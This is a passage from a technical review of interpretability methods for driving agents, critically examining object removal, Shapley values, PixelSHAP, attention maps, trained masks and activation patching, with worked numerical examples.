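Traffic lights had a large effect for their size, and the effect depended on their colour. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 m on average and by 2.241 m at its end. For green lights, the figures were 0.229 m and 0.672 m. An agent that obeys red lights would be expected to show this difference. However, the colour classifier could assign a colour to only 119 of the 531 lights, so the comparison leaves out more than three-quarters of them.

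The effects varied widely around the averages. For a quarter of the cars, removal moved the path by less than 5.4 cm, but removing one car moved it by 7.8 m. Some of the rankings were surprising. In one scene a tennis racket ranked as the most influential object, and in others a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

Panda and colleagues also counted how often each class ranked first in its scene. Cars did so in 78 scenes, people in 48 and traffic lights in 41. These counts mostly reflect how common the classes are. If the rankings were random, about 6.9% of the objects in each class would rank first, since there are 210 first places for 3,062 objects. Cars (5.0%), traffic lights (7.7%) and people (7.9%) were all close to that. Among the common classes, only trucks (16.4%) and buses (19.1%) ranked first much more often than chance.

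Large vehicles may well matter more to the agent, but removing them also changes more of the image. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked ones covered 13,932. Panda and colleagues don't report a control in which patches of the same size are painted over empty road, which would help separate the influence of a bus from the influence of repainting a large part of the image.

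### How much of the deviation is noise?

Alpamayo 1's paths vary from run to run, so interpreting a deviation of 0.229 m requires knowing how much the paths deviate when no object is removed. Panda and colleagues report neither this noise level nor how many paths they averaged for each image.

If each waypoint varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction, and each mean path averages six independent samples, two mean paths for the same image would lie about 0.36 m apart on average. This is slightly more than the mean deviation for cars. More samples would reduce the noise, as would starting the runs on both images from the same random numbers.

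Noise seems to have been a serious problem. Across the three seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three by AD stayed in the top three, and 14.6% kept their exact rank. Among all objects, 5.7% kept their rank and 34.1% moved by no more than two places. Ranking by FD gave almost the same figures. In a scene with 15 objects, random rankings would keep a top-three object in the top three in one other run 20% of the time, and in both other runs 4% of the time. The AD and FD rankings therefore contain some information, but a single run is a poor guide to which object mattered most.

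Panda and colleagues interpret the changes in ranking across the three runs as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. They may be right, but all three runs used the same images, so the changes came from the model's random sampling. Averaging many more paths would show whether the rankings stabilize.

Noise could also explain the finding that some object usually stands out. On average, the largest deviation in a scene was 2.43 standard deviations above the scene's mean. Random values can produce a similar result if most are small and a few are large. For example, among 15 values drawn from an exponential distribution, the largest is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

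For 1,468 of 2,975 objects (49.3%), removing the object brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took. In one scene, removing one car brought the path 2.49 m closer, and removing another brought it 1.90 m closer. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model relied too heavily on those cars, and see the overall figure as a sign that it doesn't simply track the most safety-critical road user. But the 49.3% is weak evidence that half the objects in a scene mislead the model, because about half of removals would also improve the path if they shifted it at random. Among the quarter of objects with the largest deviations, the size of the deviation also had almost no correlation with the change in accuracy (0.03).

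Alpamayo 1 also received unusual input, a single still image from the front camera with the images from the other five nuScenes cameras set to zero. A still image doesn't show whether a car is approaching or parked, which could explain some of the odd rankings. Inpainting keeps the edited region realistic, but the other cameras were blank for both images of every pair. The model could respond quite differently to objects when given moving images from all its cameras.

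### Following the change through the layers

Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for the original and edited images. At each layer they calculated one minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. They did this for the image tokens that covered the removed object, for all the image tokens, and for the last token before the path-generating module runs.

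In the vision encoder, the differences at the object's position were around $-10^{-7}$. Panda and colleagues conclude that the inpainted region was more self-consistent than the original. But one minus a cosine similarity can't be negative, and values this small are typical of rounding errors. Taken at face value, they would mean that removing the object didn't change the encoder's output, so a fault in the measurement seems more likely.

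The language part of the model gave clearer results. Its activations barely differed up to layer 15. After that, removing a bus had the largest effect, a difference of about 0.06 at the last layer, compared with 0.02 for trucks and almost nothing for cars and bicycles. Removing a bus also changed the tokens for the rest of the scene. At the last token, the difference peaked between layers 20 and 25 and then shrank to a median of 0.0002 at the handover.

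They then sorted the removals into four patterns, according to whether the difference at the handover and the change in the path's accuracy were each above or below their medians:

| Pattern | Difference at the handover | Change in accuracy | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | Large | Small | 16.9% |
| Silent | Small | Large | 16.9% |

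Splitting both measures at the median makes the first two shares nearly equal, and likewise the last two. The table's only independent result is therefore that the two measures agreed for 66% of removals, compared with the 50% expected if they were unrelated. Buses were coupled in 62.9% of cases, which fits their large effect on the language part.

In one of the silent cases, the path moved by 1.18 m although the last token had hardly changed. Panda and colleagues infer that the influence bypassed that token, which is unsurprising because the path module also draws directly on the image and text tokens. Random sampling could also have moved some of the paths in the silent cases.

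The same caution applies to the claim that the path module amplifies small differences, on average by a factor of 115 to 180. This factor is the difference inside the module divided by the difference at the last token. If much of the influence reaches the module by other routes, the difference at the last token can be close to zero, which makes the factor huge even without any amplification.

### When two objects have the same effect

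Better inpainting can't help with the agent that brakes for either a pedestrian or brake lights, where removing one cue at a time shows no effect. The same thing can happen at a junction with two red lights. Let each light count as 1 if it is present and red and 0 otherwise. The agent's braking score is

$$f = \max(\text{light 1}, \text{light 2}).$$

With both lights red, the score is 1. Removing either light alone leaves the score at 1, so each light has a change score of 0, but removing both lowers the score to 0. Many junctions show the same signal on several lights, so CVAA's figure for red lights may well be too low. Panda and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, giving the example of a scene where a person on the crosswalk and two red lights are all reasons to stop.

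Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, give a traffic example of the same problem. A car waits to turn left while two others approach. It would still have to wait if either one disappeared, so removing one car at a time makes both look irrelevant. They instead start from an empty road and add one object at a time. Each approaching car then forces a stop and counts as relevant.

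One study tested its method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, by feeding lists of objects directly into the planner. Applying the method to camera images would mean painting out everything except one object, which is a far larger edit than removing a single object.

Adding objects one by one also fails when the action depends on a combination of objects. Suppose an agent drives around a parked van if the other lane is free, and passes an oncoming car if nothing is parked. It stops only when both are present. Adding either one to an empty road doesn't make it stop, so both would look irrelevant.

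Shapley values deal with both cases by averaging over every order in which the objects could appear. For a set $O$ of $n$ objects, the value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq O\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the target output when only the objects in $S$ are visible. With two red lights there are two orders. Light 1 raises the braking score by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its value is one half, and the same goes for light 2.

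| Case | Removing one object | Adding one to an empty scene | Removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red lights, either one enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Van and oncoming car, both needed | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Both objects get nonzero Shapley values, but the values are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether deleting one object would have changed the action. An engineer also needs to see the results of removing each object alone and both together. A scene with 15 objects has only 105 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible, whereas exact Shapley values would require 32,768 versions of the scene.

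### PixelSHAP

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) presents PixelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the objects in an image. Goldshmidt designed it for models that answer questions about images in text. PixelSHAP hides sets of objects, asks the model the same question again, and uses the similarity between each new answer and the original as $v(S)$.

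Goldshmidt compared three ways of hiding an object. A mask that follows the object's exact outline leaves a silhouette, from which a model can often recognise it. A rectangular box hides the silhouette but may also cover neighbouring objects. The third method covers the box and then restores any neighbours inside it. In tests with GPT-4o, the plain boxes changed the answers most but were the worst at identifying the object the question was about. A big change in the output can therefore mean only that the mask covered a lot of the picture.

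*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) applied PixelSHAP to 250 street scenes. For each scene, annotators picked an object at random and wrote a driving question that required looking at it. With the third kind of mask, PixelSHAP ranked that object first for 63.8% of questions with GPT-4o and 64.7% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A version of RISE that hides random sets of objects ranked it first for 43.1% and 47.6%, respectively. Always choosing the largest object matched the annotators' choice for 38.4% of questions.

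These scores measure agreement with people, and people can be wrong about what a driving system uses. In an example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, a car stops before a junction and gives way. An annotated dataset from earlier research labels such a car as important, but adding it to the scene did not change Autoware's path.

PixelSHAP can also miss redundancy between objects, which Shapley values are meant to reveal. To save time, it first hides each object on its own and then samples some larger combinations. Goldshmidt justifies this with an earlier result in which hiding items one at a time gave a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. But with two red lights, hiding them one at a time gives zero for both, so the estimate depends entirely on whether the later samples hide them together. The traffic study reports 100 to 300 queries for a scene with 10 to 15 objects in one passage, but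 only two to three times the number of objects in another, which leaves few queries for combinations.

The larger problem with using PixelSHAP for a driving agent is that it scores changes in the wording of the agent's answer. Two answers can be worded alike but recommend opposite actions, and the agent's path can change while its answer stays the same. Measuring changes in the planned speed or the braking score instead of text similarity would fix this. Realistic inpainting could also replace the masks, but each combination of objects would then need its own edited image.

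### Removing the object that the model named

A vision-language-action model can give a possible reason for its action in text. If it writes that it is moving right because of a stopped truck, an analyst can remove the truck from the image and check whether the text and the path change. Manalu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

Their edits were more thorough than those in CVAA. They tracked each named object through every frame and camera view in which it was visible, and corrected the outlines by hand. To choose an editing tool, they asked five people to rate samples from three candidates. ObjectClear scored highest, with 4.61 out of 5 against 3.65 and 3.40, partly because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare. They discarded any scene in which traces of the object remained, such as the glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights. This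 left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They used the same random seed for the original and edited versions of each scene to limit the noise from sampling.

After an object was removed from the image, the models' written reasons no longer mentioned it, but their paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how far the paths moved.

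This kind of mismatch may not result from the edit. On unedited scenes where the model announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. Both rates are about what a coin toss would give. AutoVLA's path matched in 66 of 74 cases. For the two Alpamayo models, a changed sentence is therefore poor evidence that the removed object had influenced the steering, and the analyst has to compare the paths themselves.

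## Attention maps and trained masks

Object removal needs an image editor and a fresh run of the agent for every object. A driving model with an attention layer produces a map with almost no extra computation, because it already calculates a weight for each part of the image when choosing an action. Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second network to draw its saliency maps. With either approach, training can produce a map that looks right but doesn't match what influenced the action.

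### Filtering an attention map

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a steering network with an attention layer and a test of which highlighted areas affected the steering. Five convolutional layers, with filters like PilotNet's, turn a frame of 80 by 160 pixels into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each with 64 features. The attention layer scores each cell using its features and the memory of an LSTM, which carries information over from earlier frames. A softmax then turns the 200 scores into weights. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight and passes the results to the LSTM, which predicts the inverse of the turning radius. The heatmap is the grid of weights, enlarged and smoothed.

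Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving from the Comma.ai, Udacity and HCE datasets. Attention did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. On the Comma.ai test drives, for example, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

They expected some highlighted areas to have no effect on the steering. Road signs often stand among trees and bushes, so the attention layer has to pass on features from the foliage before later layers can rule out a sign. To remove such areas from the map, they added a filter:

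1. Sample 500 points from the attention maps of a series of frames, with more points where the weights are higher.
2. Group the points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins densely packed points and discards isolated ones.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster and set every pixel inside it to zero.
4. Run the network again, and keep the cluster only if the steering prediction gets worse.

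The filter rejected 62% of the attended areas on Comma.ai and 58% on HCE, so most of the areas that a viewer would have taken for causes of the steering failed the check. Kim and Canny give no figure for Udacity.

The exact percentages depend on the test. Blacking out a shape can itself disturb the steering, which would let an irrelevant cluster pass. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car in its lane, the filter could reject both when it masks them one at a time. The fourth step also makes debugging harder, because masking an area that misled the network would improve the prediction, and the filter would then delete the area an engineer is looking for. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the test as a search for any effect on the output, which would keep such an area. The filter also never tests areas with little attention, although these can matter too.

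### Why a weight is not an influence

An attention layer adds up the values $v_i$ of all positions, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the braking score is such a sum and each value is a single number. A patch of road has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and a pedestrian has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The road contributes 0.09 to the score and the pedestrian 0.5. The attention map shows the road nine times as bright as the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian contributes more than five times as much. A value can also be negative, in which case a bright spot marks evidence against braking.

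In a model with several attention layers, each token contains information from other tokens after the first layer. For example, the token for a patch of sky might get 80% of its content from a pedestrian's token in the first layer. If the next layer then puts all its attention weight on the sky token, a map of that layer highlights the sky, although most of the information came from the pedestrian.

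Information can also bypass the attention weights. A transformer block normally adds its result to the token it received, so a token's content moves forward even if no other token attends to it. In Kim and Canny's network, each cell depends on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, so features of a car can affect the steering through a cell some distance from it. The LSTM's starting memory comes from an unweighted average of the first frame's features.

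Finally, different attention weights can give the same output. If two lane markings have equal values, moving all the weight from one to the other leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Kim and Canny trained versions of their network with a penalty that spread the attention more widely. The strongest penalty gave visibly broader maps on Comma.ai, but the steering error was 2.44 degrees, compared with 2.52 without it.

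### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued over this question mainly in work on language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that a model's attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives an example in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. Shifting the attention to where John went, which was irrelevant to the question, hardly changed the model's answer. This is the same situation as the two lane markings, since both people went to the same place.

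The main reply is that the existence of other weights doesn't make the learned ones meaningless. "Attention is not not Explanation", by Wiegreffe and Pinter, found that the artificial weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). It also found that fixing all the weights at the same value worked about as well as learning them on some datasets, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). Attention can explain little on tasks like those, but it may explain more where the model depends on it. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and find that it has a causal role in tasks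 that depend on context.

The two sides partly answer different questions. If other attention weights give the same prediction, the original ones were not necessary, but they may still have produced it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured the weights' effect directly by changing them in trained text classifiers. Setting the highest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, although the highest weights generally mattered more than the lowest. Ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which seems the fairest summary of the evidence.

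*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes a similar intervention on Alpamayo-R1. The intervention adds a number $b$ to the attention scores of the tokens that cover a chosen road user, which multiplies their weights by $e^b$ before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. This shifted the planned path, though the paper doesn't claim that the new path was better. The written reasoning never changed, but an audit showed that the intervention had reached only the module that generates the path, so the experiment didn't test whether the reasoning depends on attention to the road user.

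### Shaping attention during training

Some researchers build or train a driving model so that its map is easier to read. This may make the map more faithful, because the model comes to depend on the highlighted regions, or it may only make the map more plausible.

Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues used attention maps in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (2020). Their network divides the camera image into 48 fixed, overlapping regions, calculates a weight for each, and predicts the steering angle from the sum of the weighted features. Each navigation command, such as "turn left" or "follow lane", has its own attention layer, so the same scene gives a different map for each command. In the CARLA simulator, the car completed 84% of test drives, compared with 69% for a version without attention. The version without attention also processed the image as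 a whole instead of by region, so attention may not account for the entire gain.

This design makes the weights more meaningful than those in a deep transformer, because the features reach the steering only through the weighted sum. A region with a weight of zero adds nothing to that sum. However, the network computes each weight from all 48 regions, so a cyclist in a region with almost no weight could still change the steering by shifting weight among the other regions.

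The map is also coarse, because even the smallest regions cover an eighth of the image. Training the network without these 32 small regions lowered its success rate by only 2.5 points on average, so it didn't need most of the map's finer detail to drive. Cultrera and colleagues show maps that fit the commands, with the right side of the road highlighted for right turns, but they didn't mask the highlighted regions to test whether those regions affected the driving.

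Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, started from a model whose maps nobody could interpret. The model, CIL++, combines three camera views in a transformer. They report that even when it drove perfectly, its activation maps were "far from human-readable". To change this, they made a target mask $M$ for each training image from the simulator's labels. It marks nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. They then added a penalty for the difference between the mask and the attention $A$ in the last transformer layer, with both scaled to sum to one:

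$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \ln\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model needs the masks only during training. The table compares its driving with and without the penalty in weather that it had not seen in training. The test town was also new to the models trained on 14 hours of data, but not to those trained on 55 hours:

| Training data | Method | Destination reached | Infraction score (1 = none) |
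|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | CIL++ | 41% | 0.77 |
| 14 hours | With attention penalty | 79% | 0.92 |
| 14 hours | With penalty and noisy masks | 71% | 0.87 |
| 55 hours | CIL++ | 70% | 0.51 |
| 55 hours | With attention penalty | 73% | 0.70 |

The guided maps clearly outline the labelled objects, and the better driving suggests that the penalty helped the model learn useful features, especially from limited data. But the maps are weak evidence about any single decision. The penalty pushes attention toward every labelled object within range, whether or not it affects the decision. If a guided model brakes for a red light while a pedestrian stands on the pavement, the map should highlight both. The penalty also applies to only one layer, after three earlier layers have mixed the tokens. In one scene, the original and guided models both braked correctly for a pedestrian, but only the guided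 model's map was readable. Porres and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so they showed that the maps became more plausible but did not test whether they were faithful.

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) add a training term that encourages their model's feature maps to respond to different places, without specifying which places. The term scales each map so that its cells sum to at most one, takes the highest value at each cell across all the maps, and rewards a large sum of those values. Two equally strong maps that peak sharply at the same cell give a sum of about 1, while peaks at different cells give about 2. On one set of CARLA routes, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9.

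The heatmaps came from EigenCAM, which finds the main pattern in a layer's activations and doesn't use the driving output. The evaluation compared them with the outlines of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the maps went from covering 9% of these objects' area to covering 30%, but the share of the highlighted area that fell on the objects stayed at about 2%. Together these figures suggest that the highlighted area grew roughly threefold, and a larger highlight covers more of any object by chance.

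Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report the correlation between total saliency and steering. For the output that controls the car directly, it was +0.122 in their model and −0.223 in the original. They treat the positive sign as evidence of better attention and state that saliency explains about three times as much of the variation in steering as before. However, squaring the correlations gives 1.5% of the variation for their model and 5.0% for the original, so saliency explains about a third as much. For the steering derived from the model's planned path, the share explained rose, but only from 0.4% to 3.5%. The driving improved, but the tests don't establish that the maps became more faithful.

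Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, trained a network to predict an action and the reasons for it from a dashcam image. There are four actions, such as stopping, and 21 reasons, such as a red light. The network feeds its action probabilities into the part that predicts the reasons. This should make the two more consistent, but it also lets the network predict a usual reason for the action without finding it in the image. A network that predicted only reasons had an F1 score (a measure of agreement with human labels) of 0.607 when the researchers gave it the correct actions and 0.542 when they gave it predicted actions.

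Although the network has attention layers, its published heatmaps come from Grad-CAM. The target output is the average of the action and reason scores, so an object can be highlighted even if it affected only the reason. In one rainy scene, the network wrongly predicted "turn left" but correctly recognised an obstacle on the left, which the heatmap highlighted. Hosseini Azad and colleagues infer that the model had focused on the obstacle and still made the wrong decision, but the obstacle may have been highlighted only because it raised the reason score. Separate maps for the action and the reason would show whether it also affected the action.

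The network's joint F1 score was 0.487, compared with 0.462 for an earlier model. This score measures plausibility, since it counts an action and its reason as correct only when both match the human labels. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a model to refer to selected image patches while it reasons, using annotations that people have reviewed. The selected features are fed into the model's later reasoning, so they can affect the action, but only changing them would show whether they do.

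### Masks for a finished agent

A mask generator is a second network trained to explain an agent while the agent's weights stay fixed. It receives the agent's image and outputs a mask with values from 0 (hide) to 1 (keep). Once trained, it needs only one pass per frame.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, built a generator called SSINet. It reuses the agent's own feature extractor and adds a decoder that produces the mask. They trained the decoder on 50,000 frames, each paired with the agent's action, to minimise

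$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f(m \odot x) - f(x)\right\|^2 + \beta\,\|m\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the image, $m$ is the mask and $f(x)$ is the agent's action. The first term rewards a mask that leaves the action unchanged. The second adds up the mask's values and so rewards hiding as much as possible, with $\beta$ setting the balance.

SSINet was tested on two Atari games and on Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent controls speed and steering. In Duckietown, the masks kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the middle. Raising $\beta$ shrank the masks towards the inner sides of the lines and the parts closest to the car.

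SSINet finds a part of the image that is sufficient for the action, but not necessarily everything that influenced it. If an agent brakes for either a pedestrian or brake lights, keeping one of the two is enough. The second term favours whichever takes up less space, so the mask could show only the brake lights. In principle, the generator could also cut the image into a shape that makes the agent steer left, even if no such shape influenced the original decision.

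On nine of ten Duckietown maps, the agent earned more reward with masked images than with the originals. Its driving would have stayed the same if the masks had hidden only things it ignored, so they probably also hid background that had been distracting it. Shi and colleagues take the higher rewards as proof that the masks highlight the relevant information. That may be true of information relevant to the task, but a mask that hides a distraction also hides a cause of the original agent's mistakes.

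They also used the masks to explain failures. On an unfamiliar map, the agent got stuck at a corner beside a lake and grass, and the mask had shifted from the road line to this background. They attribute the failure to the agent's attention, but the scene may also have confused the mask decoder, and the mask alone can't show which of the two networks failed.

### VisionMask

VisionMask, the generator with which Zuo and colleagues draw one mask $m_i$ per action, fills the hidden parts with a reference image $r$, usually the game's background:

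$$x_i = x \odot m_i + r \odot (1-m_i)$$

Let $z_{ij}$ be the agent's raw score for action $j$ when it receives the image through the mask for action $i$. If the agent chose action $a$ on the original image, two of the training terms are, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = -\ln\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\ln\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}.$$

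The first compares actions under one mask and rewards a mask for $a$ that makes the agent choose $a$. The second compares masks and rewards a mask for $a$ that supports $a$ more strongly than the other masks do. Suppose an agent brakes for a pedestrian and its raw scores are as follows:

| Mask in use | Brake | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

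The top row gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = 0.07$ because the braking mask almost guarantees braking. The first column gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = 0.49$ because the left-turn mask also supports braking, perhaps by leaving the pedestrian visible. Training would therefore push the pedestrian out of the left-turn mask. This makes the masks easier to tell apart, but it can hide shared evidence. If the pedestrian was also a reason to swerve left, the left-turn mask would no longer show it.

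A third term rewards equal action probabilities when the agent receives only the parts that the mask hides. The last term controls the mask's size by penalising the difference between its average value and a set level, such as 0.1. The researchers want this term to limit only the maximum size and to allow empty masks, but with a level of 0.1, their formula penalises a mask that covers 1% of the frame as much as one that covers 19%. The mask for a small traffic light could therefore include irrelevant surroundings.

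Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with other methods on six games and simulators, including Enduro and Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. They measured how often the masked image led to the original action. They also averaged the probability of that action while removing pixels from the image (deletion, where lower is better) or adding them back (insertion, where higher is better), starting with the most important. Explainer is an earlier mask generator for image classifiers:

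| Method | Enduro: same action | Deletion | Insertion | Highway-env: same action | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 98.7% | 32.9 | 41.2 | 98.1% | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| Explainer | 90.2% | 34.2 | 33.1 | 95.0% | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| RISE | 90.3% | 37.6 | 39.1 | 82.5% | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| SARFA | 27.9% | 33.3 | 33.4 | 97.6% | 20.4 | 25.6 |

VisionMask's large lead over SARFA in Enduro comes partly from its training, which rewards masks that preserve the action, while SARFA's scores were never meant to serve as masks. On deletion and insertion, which are fairer comparisons, VisionMask leads the next-best method by only 0.2 to 2.1 points. The scores also depend on the fill. In Super Mario, filling with the background gave an insertion score of 67.5 and black gave 51.7, but black did better on deletion.

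In one Enduro scene, the agent was moving left at constant speed, and VisionMask highlighted the car in front. When the researchers removed that car from the image, the agent accelerated, which is more direct evidence that the car influenced its action. They also showed maps to 63 people, and more than 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent, which is a measure of plausibility.

### Combining attention with gradients

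A gradient can tie attention weights to a particular action without training another network. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, applied this idea to models that guide a robot through a building by following written instructions. For each instruction word $i$ and image patch $j$, they multiply the attention weight $A_{ij}$ by the gradient of the chosen action's raw score $F$:

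$$M_{ij} = \sum_{l,h} c_{lh}\,\max\left(0,\; A_{ij}^{lh}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ij}^{lh}}\right)$$

The sum covers the attention heads $h$ in several layers $l$, and $c_{lh}$ gives more weight to heads with larger gradients. The product of a patch's attention weight and its gradient estimates how much the action's score would fall if that attention weight were zero. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 4 scores 0.2. This corrects the main fault of a raw attention map, but it leaves out evidence against the action.

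Robots that follow instructions also draw on earlier images. If a robot told to walk past a pool table stops in front of a television, the television may be clearest in an earlier frame. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate which part of the instruction each frame relates to, and use earlier frames from the same stage to adjust the current map. A filter then suppresses isolated bright patches unless they are strongly linked to a word in the instruction.

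They tested the result by masking the highlighted regions and measuring the fall in the chosen action's log-likelihood. Because any mask can disturb a model, they subtracted the average effect of random masks:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q_{\text{clean}}}{q_{\text{masked}}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{q_{\text{clean}}}{q_{\text{random},r}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of the chosen action and $R$ is the number of random masks. If masking the highlighted regions lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and random masks lower it to 0.7, then $\Delta = 0.69 - 0.13 = 0.56$. The correction is fair only if the random masks match the highlighted regions in size and shape.

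On R2R, a standard set of navigation instructions, the paper's method had a $\Delta$ of 0.320, compared with 0.177 for Grad-CAM. A $\Delta$ of 0.320 means that masking the highlighted regions left the action's probability about 27% lower than random masking did. On a second set, RxR, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.285 and 0.278. The paper's method also led on plausibility, which measures agreement with objects relevant to the instruction, by 42% to 29% on RxR. The paper's overall score combines plausibility with $\Delta$, so the method's clear overall lead on RxR comes almost entirely from plausibility.

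These robots choose among discrete actions, each with its own probability, and Yao and colleagues leave continuous control to future work.

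## Measuring changes in hidden features

A heatmap shows which image regions influenced an agent's action, but not which properties of those regions mattered. If the map highlights the car ahead, the agent may have responded to the car's distance, its brake lights or its colour. These properties share the same pixels, but the network may represent them in different hidden features, which an analyst can test one at a time.

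Panda and colleagues recorded how much removing an object from the image changed the activations in each layer of Alpamayo 1, but not whether those changes affected the model's path. Comparing activations can't show that, so an analyst has to change an activation while keeping the image the same.

### Replacing an activation

Activation patching applies the change score to a hidden activation instead of an image region. The analyst runs the network on an image and records the target output. On a second run with the same image, the analyst overwrites one activation with a reference value and lets the later layers continue from there. The change score of activation $i$ is

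$$\Delta_i = f(z) - f(z^{\,i\leftarrow r}),$$

where $z$ is the list of activations at that layer and $r$ is the reference value.

Replacing a hidden activation avoids painting over part of the image, but the result depends on the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation, and consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. They generally prefer a value copied from a second input that differs from the first in one respect. For a car waiting at a red light, the second input could be the same scene with a green light. The test then identifies activations that represent the colour of the light, but not those that only represent the presence of a junction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of replacement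 value and output measure can change the conclusions.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying the green-light value into the red-light run tests whether the activation was needed for braking, while copying the red-light value into the green-light run tests whether it is enough to cause braking. If either of two features can trigger braking, only the second test reveals them. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components in language models, which become active when another component fails and make up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a driving model behaved the same way, a feature that normally adds 1.0 to the braking score would get a change score of only 0.3.

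### Estimating the change from a gradient

Activation patching needs a new run for every activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applies the gradient estimate of the change score to hidden activations. It covers all of them at once, using one forward run on each of the two inputs and one backward pass:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - r_i)$$

Suppose the output is $f(z) = z^2$, the activation is 3 and the reference is 1. The exact change is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at 3 is $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the estimate is $6 \times (3-1) = 12$, which is 50% more than the exact change. The estimate is too high because it uses a slope of 6 over the whole interval, while the actual slope falls to 2 at the reference. Using the gradient at the reference instead would give $2 \times 2 = 4$, which is too low.

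Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes:

$$\Delta \approx f'(z)(z-r) - \tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)(z-r)^2$$

In the example, $f''(z) = 2$, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 4 = 4$ and the result is exactly 8. Results are less exact in real networks. In tests on fourteen combinations of language model and task, the plain estimate's average error for the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The one-step correction reduced the error in thirteen cases but raised it from 22% to 47% in the other, where the activations changed too much for a single step.

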